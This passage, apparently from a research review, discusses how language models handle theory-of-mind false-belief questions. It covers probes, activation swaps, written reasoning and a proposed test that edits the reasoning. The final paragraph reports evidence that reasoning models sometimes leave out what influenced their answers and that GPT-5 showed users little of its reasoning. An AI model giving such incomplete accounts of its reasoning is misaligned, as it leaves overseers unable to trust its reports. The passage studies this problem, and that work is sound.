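The earlier probing and swapping experiments mostly concern models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Anything such a model infers about Noor has to reach the answer through its activations. A reasoning model can first write, "Noor did not see the swap, so she thinks the pitcher contains oat milk," and then copy the answer from its own text. A probe at the last token might then detect only the word the model is about to copy. Steele and colleagues' router might also have little effect, because the choice between reporting belief and reality has already been made in the text.

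Some prompting methods explicitly split the task into two steps. Perspective-taking prompts, which de Haan and colleagues describe, instruct the model to filter the story down to what the character knows before it answers. For Noor, the filtered story would leave out the swap, so the belief question would become an ordinary reading-comprehension question.

Written reasoning does not always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than non-reasoning counterparts, and often failed when their reasoning was very long. Limiting the length of the reasoning improved their results, and non-reasoning models improved when asked to write out some steps. The gains may be larger for stronger models and harder questions, since reasoning roughly tripled the frontier models' average score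 on the questions with four names from You et al.

The studies of model internals could still describe part of what a reasoning model does. The model computes every word of its reasoning from activations, so a lookback or a router might operate when it writes "so she thinks". Researchers could test this by running the same probes and swaps at that point instead of at the final answer.

The written reasoning alone is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. De Haan and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models sometimes leave out what influenced them, and they found that GPT-5 often showed users little of its reasoning. A more direct test would be to change Noor's belief to almond milk in the written reasoning and let the model continue. The model would be relying on what it had written if it then answered "almond milk", but if it still answered "oat milk", it would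 have another source of information about her belief, which researchers could look for in its activations.
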